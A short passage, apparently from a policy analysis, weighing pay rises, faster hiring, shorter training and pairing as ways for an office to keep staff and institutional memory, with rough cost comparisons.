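The three improvements together add less than the sum of their separate gains, because an office that loses fewer people has fewer posts to fill and fewer recruits to train. In this calculation, faster hiring and shorter training don't preserve institutional memory, and pairing protects it better than the pay rise does. Faster hiring adds enough output to make up for what pairing takes away.

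The pay rise is harder to justify by output alone. It would cost about $1.8 million a year for some 92 staff and produce the extra work of five or six experienced people, who would cost about $1.4 million at $250,000 each. Hiring those people would be cheaper, but the office usually can't, because nobody on the job market has spent three years learning how a particular company answers the office's questions.
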